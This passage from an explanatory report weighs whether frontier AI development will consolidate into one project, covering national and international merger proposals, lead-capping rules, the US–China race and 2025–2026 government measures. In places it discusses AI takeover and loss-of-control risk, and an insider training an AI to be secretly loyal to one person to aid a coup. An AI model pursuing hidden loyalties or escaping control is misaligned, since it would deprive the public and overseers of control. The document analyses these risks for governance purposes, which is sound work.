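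The government can seize a data centre, but this advantage depends on officials realising in time that they have a reason to use it. A company that kept its most capable system secret, and whose executives or AI systems already advised those officials, would be much harder to stop than one that openly challenged the state.

### Rivals that combine

A race that nobody wins outright can still end in a singleton if the projects later merge or accept a common authority. Suppose the leader has 25 units of research effort and four rivals have 15 each. No single rival can match the leader, but together the four have 60 units. They might pool their work because they fear the leader, and the leader might offer to join them before it falls behind.

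Kokotajlo expects such alliances to be harder to form than trade blocs, because AI research depends on small numbers of talented people talking to one another. He also points out that a successful alliance is in effect another project, which could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. An alliance formed to stop one project from dominating may therefore come to dominate, though with more people in charge.

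Rival projects could come under a common authority without merging, by agreeing to obey a body that inspects them and limits what they build. If that body could enforce its decisions on everyone, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no project had ever been far ahead. Rivals of roughly equal strength have more reason to sign such an agreement than a leader that expects to win. For a joint project, Forethought recommends temporary rules that the members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It expects people to be better at designing a permanent arrangement once they have advanced AI to help.

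### Can rules cap a lead?

In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest three ways governments could keep several projects in the race without waiting for rivals to catch up. Outsiders would oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It would also have to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

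If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and the amount needed for a given quality halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, effective computing power grows tenfold in a little over 11 months. Rivals could buy a model about that far behind the leader's, which would help a project two years behind but not one seven months behind.

This rule has the advantage of tightening as progress accelerates. If effective computing power grew ten times as fast, a tenfold lead would put the leader only about five weeks ahead. A rule that made the leader share every model after six months would instead allow a larger lead as progress accelerated. If effective computing power doubled every two weeks, the leader could be 8,192 times ahead by the time it had to share.

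Cheap access to the leader's AI benefits customers, and rivals can use it for their own research if the terms allow, but the leader could cut them off as soon as they became a threat. A company that buys the weights keeps them, and can study and improve them if it has enough chips. But weights are easier to steal once several companies hold copies, and forcing the leader to sell them reduces what it earns from its investment.

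Hadshar and Davidson believe that measures like these could make the risk of a decisive strategic advantage very low if governments carried them out well, though the leader would still be extremely powerful. But officials would have to enforce the rules during the takeoff, against a company whose systems they might not fully understand. They would also need an accurate figure for the effective computing power of a model the company had not released.

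Foreign rivalry makes such rules less attractive to the leading project's government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, so that they can slow down without falling behind. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A government that doesn't know how large a lead it needs will hesitate to spread its best company's models among more buyers, even domestic ones, if each extra copy gives a foreign power another chance to steal them.

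## Will governments combine the projects, and what would that change?

A government that fears foreign theft, or a domestic company that nobody can check, could go beyond regulation and put the leading projects under one command. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in which countries would take part and what would happen to the companies.

### One country, several countries or several companies

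In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But the commission also asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A government could carry out that advice by paying several rival companies, so the programme would not necessarily have merged their projects.

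In his 2024 essays, Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the AI companies might continue as contractors, like Boeing in defence, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. That would still be a single project, because the researchers would work under one command.

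Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a joint project and includes a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they help make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than a set amount of computing (10²⁷ operations at first). The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

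Votes would be allocated by share in the project, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and its leaders could shut down the data centres.

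The United States might accept these limits in return for money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and several countries could start a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Forethought considers such threats far-fetched today but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed AGI was close.

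The proposal tentatively ranks a joint project above an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the United Nations. Its author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. The design would combine the work of allies more reliably than that of rivals, and if China stayed out, there would still be at least two projects.

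Governments could instead leave the companies separate and regulate them. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body's approval before any company trains a significantly more capable system. They also describe a central project that would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. Companies would then adapt models nearly as good as the project's best and sell access to them. In both arrangements, a central authority would control the most dangerous step and companies would compete for customers.

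### What would one Western project change?

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several. They expect a merger to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. A merger would also end some useful competition. Rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

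The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project would have more chips and might get further ahead, and a country with a larger lead can more easily slow down later. But bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could reduce the gain. China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more AI technology or blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips. A government that had created a project to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead.

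A merger would probably make theft both harder and more tempting. Hadshar and Davidson argue that the effect would depend on the thief. Stronger defences would probably stop a criminal group or a small state, which would limit the spread of dangerous systems. They would be less likely to keep out China, which has far more resources and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and no competitor would have the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everybody else would probably have worse AI. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

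Together these changes would make a coup easier. Someone inside the project might train its AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and there would be fewer independent experts to notice. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in how the world used AI.

Rules could limit this power, for example by requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, stay out of political lobbying and let many companies sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules less reliable than competition, because a rival has to keep improving its offer to survive, while a government can drop a policy. They had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. But competition might not last either, since a few large companies might collude or one might win.

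Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, because the benefits probably don't outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

They name several things that would change their minds. Governments might be unable to protect more than one project or to regulate a race between companies. China might not speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacks chips. Someone might design a single project with reliable limits on its power. A good single project might be politically achievable when good regulation of several was not. A merger might also prove inevitable, and then the only question would be how to do it well.

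The remaining reason is the relative size of the risks. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. As a made-up example, suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 8%. If the takeover risk is 10%, the merger lowers it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the takeover risk is 40%, the merger lowers it by eight points, which is more than the three it adds. Two people who agree about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to merge because they start with different estimates of the takeover risk.

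### The case for one project

Competition among a country's own companies can keep them from using its lead over foreign rivals to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks safety may require developers to delay by six months in the middle of the takeoff, or to move much of their computing to safety research. By earlier estimates, the United States was about seven months ahead of China, but at times its leading companies were only about a week apart. An American company that stopped for six months would fall behind another American company long before China caught up. A merged project could spend most of the seven months on safety without falling behind China.

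A single project also gives fewer people the chance to make a fatal mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose five projects each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that at least one releases its system is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10% for a single project.

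Real projects use similar tests and would often make the same mistake, so the true difference is probably smaller. But one unusually reckless project would be enough to make it larger. Most of the models of racing also predict more danger with more competitors.

A strict common rule could achieve much of this without a merger. If every American company had to stop for six months, none would fall behind the others. But managers of a merged project could see what every team was doing, whereas a regulator would have to check whether each company was complying. Forethought adds that a project with a monopoly could delay the most dangerous military and economic uses of AI while speeding up others.

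But a monopoly will be cautious only if the people who control it are. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States would make safety an important goal, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about it. They add that an American monopoly could protect the country from a would-be dictator abroad but could also strengthen one at home.

### How would a rival country respond?

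If one country pools its chips, the effect on its lead depends on what its rival does. By Gan's formula, merging three equal projects cuts the time they need for the takeoff from 18 months to about 12.5. Suppose the three projects are American and China's leading project needs 25 months. If China changed nothing, the merger would raise the American lead from 7 months to about 12.5.

China could then merge its own projects. If it has three equal ones, merging them cuts their time from 25 months to about 18 and shrinks the lead to less than six months. If it has five, the lead falls to three months, because merging helps a country more when its work is split among more projects.

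| What happens | American project finishes | Chinese project finishes | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges | 18.0 months | 25.0 months | 7.0 months |
| The US merges three projects | 12.5 months | 25.0 months | 12.5 months |
| Both merge three | 12.5 months | 18.2 months | 5.8 months |
| The US merges three, China five | 12.5 months | 15.5 months | 3.0 months |
| Both merge three, and the US wastes half its chips | 15.8 months | 18.2 months | 2.4 months |

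When both countries merge three projects, the American lead shrinks in months but grows from 39% to 46% of the American takeoff. Whether this makes the United States safer depends on what it needs the lead for. A six-month safety pause would no longer fit within the lead, because a faster takeoff doesn't shorten the pause. A country that hoped to dominate by finishing first might be no worse off.

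The Chinese figures assume that Beijing could persuade or force rival companies to share chips and secrets without any drawbacks. Hadshar and Davidson accept that China might do this faster than the United States. China has fewer chips to pool, but it might acquire more. Situational Awareness argues that power supplies will limit the largest data centres more than chips will, and that over the previous decade China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

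China might find it easier to steal American work. In the earlier example, theft would cut the US lead from seven months to one, so a 30% chance of theft reduced the expected lead to 5.2 months. If only the United States merges its projects, its expected lead grows unless the chance of theft rises to nearly two-thirds. If each country merges three projects into one, the chance of theft would have to fall to about one in eight to keep the expected lead at 5.2 months.

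Preventing theft could create a different danger by giving rivals a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. Under these assumptions, if spying lets rivals keep up, a country gains nothing by racing. If spying fails, rivals could lose their independence, so they may attack before the project is finished.

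They see three possible ways to avoid this outcome and doubt all of them. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no reason to race them. The leader might hide its progress, but the energy use, construction and suppliers of such a large project would be visible. Or the rival might hold back because it still expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

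In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country which tried to dominate through AI could expect rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking data centres. Their strategy relies on this threat, because governments that expect sabotage may decide not to try. This resembles nuclear deterrence, except that rivals threaten to disable a project before it succeeds rather than retaliate afterwards.

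Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that governments would go so far. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a project, and bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself very quickly.

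A merger could make an attack more likely. Rivals would take it as a sign that the government considered AGI close and wanted to build it first. A merger might also put the work in fewer places, and Katzke and Futerman warn that this would leave the project more exposed to a single strike. But a joint project that spread its data centres across several countries would be harder to disable, and an attacker would have to fight all of its members.

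### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman believe that informed governments would prefer a deal. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too, but would race if the other raced. In their example, interpreted to fit this description, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

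With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This low threshold, which makes cooperation look easy, depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. Someone who thinks a well-run American project could win safely would give mutual restraint a lower value than someone who expects such a project to end in war or loss of control.

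Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might build a system it considered dangerous. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers either outcome a disaster, it would go ahead. If it put the chance of China building one below 10%, it would do better to wait.

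Rendall and colleagues argue that Americans may be overestimating that chance. China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence, and neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost the entire story of such a race. If they are right, merging the American projects to win a race with China could start that race. But a country's public behaviour is limited evidence of what it is doing in secret.

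Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would probably collapse. Once both governments understood what superintelligence could do, each would fear that the other was about to break it, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be separate from ordinary commercial AI. That might be true of a secret government programme, but AI companies often train new models on the same kind of chips they use to serve customers, so inspectors would need to know what those chips were being used for.

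Sharing safety research would require less trust than combining projects, since no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two countries still had separate arsenals.

### What have governments done?

None of the main measures of 2025 and 2026 merges a country's leading AI developers. South Korea's frontier programme comes closest, since it will put most of the state's new money behind one lead developer.

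| Measure | What it does | Effect on the projects |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus plan (August 2025) | Promotes the use of AI across the economy | Leaves them separate |
| Genesis Mission (US, November 2025) | Gives scientific teams money, models and computing power | Coordinates some scientific work, but leaves AI developers separate |
| Executive order on AI and cybersecurity (US, June 2026) | Asks developers for early access to advanced models | Leaves them separate |
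| White House Accord (September 2026) | Commits six companies to safety controls and audits | Coordinates safety practices, but leaves the companies separate |
| US–China dialogue (September 2026) | Lets officials discuss AI | Coordinates governments at most |
| Super Intelligence Force (US, October 2026) | Coordinates federal policy | Leaves them separate |
| South Korea's frontier programme (from March 2027) | Funds one lead developer | Concentrates state money, but other developers can continue |

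The Genesis Mission, which drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project when it began, is a platform for science, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The mission's first 297 projects cover fields from fusion to biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contribute, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026), so rivals are supplying the same programme without sharing how they build their models. The scientific teams typically keep the rights to what they invent, as MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* explains.

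The Genesis Mission is also small. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. These commitments total less than 1% of what the five biggest American spenders plan to invest in 2026. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, and as of late November they had not agreed on a budget for the mission.

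President Trump has used the race with China as a reason to leave companies alone. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order because he didn't want to get "in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reports. The version he signed in June asks companies to voluntarily provide about a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

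The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking others. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

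These choices weaken one part of Hadshar and Davidson's case. They compared a merger with several fairly well-regulated projects, but so far the American projects are under voluntary rules. That doesn't necessarily favour a merger, since the government that declined to regulate the companies strictly would also be in charge of the single project. Hadshar and Davidson expected this problem, as they thought either arrangement would need a competent government to go well.

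Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It will coordinate policy and will not run a laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so it is less of a national project than its name suggests. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role.

Clayton seems unlikely to recommend merging the rival projects. The charter of the Super Intelligence Force, which he heads, warns against regulation that could stifle competition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that another of the force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces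 antitrust law. But Clayton also calls AI a national security issue and says "The risk of not being first is high". A government that believed this could come to favor a merger if China took the lead.

China has also left its developers separate. Its AI Plus plan focuses mainly on using AI in industry and public services, and encourages open models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu continue to develop competing models. Beijing could still combine them quickly in a crisis, but as long as these companies publish their best models, they share knowledge that a national project would keep secret.

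In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it would do little to show whether either country was secretly building superintelligence. For that, the talks would have to lead to inspections, which would require both governments to open their most valuable companies to a rival.
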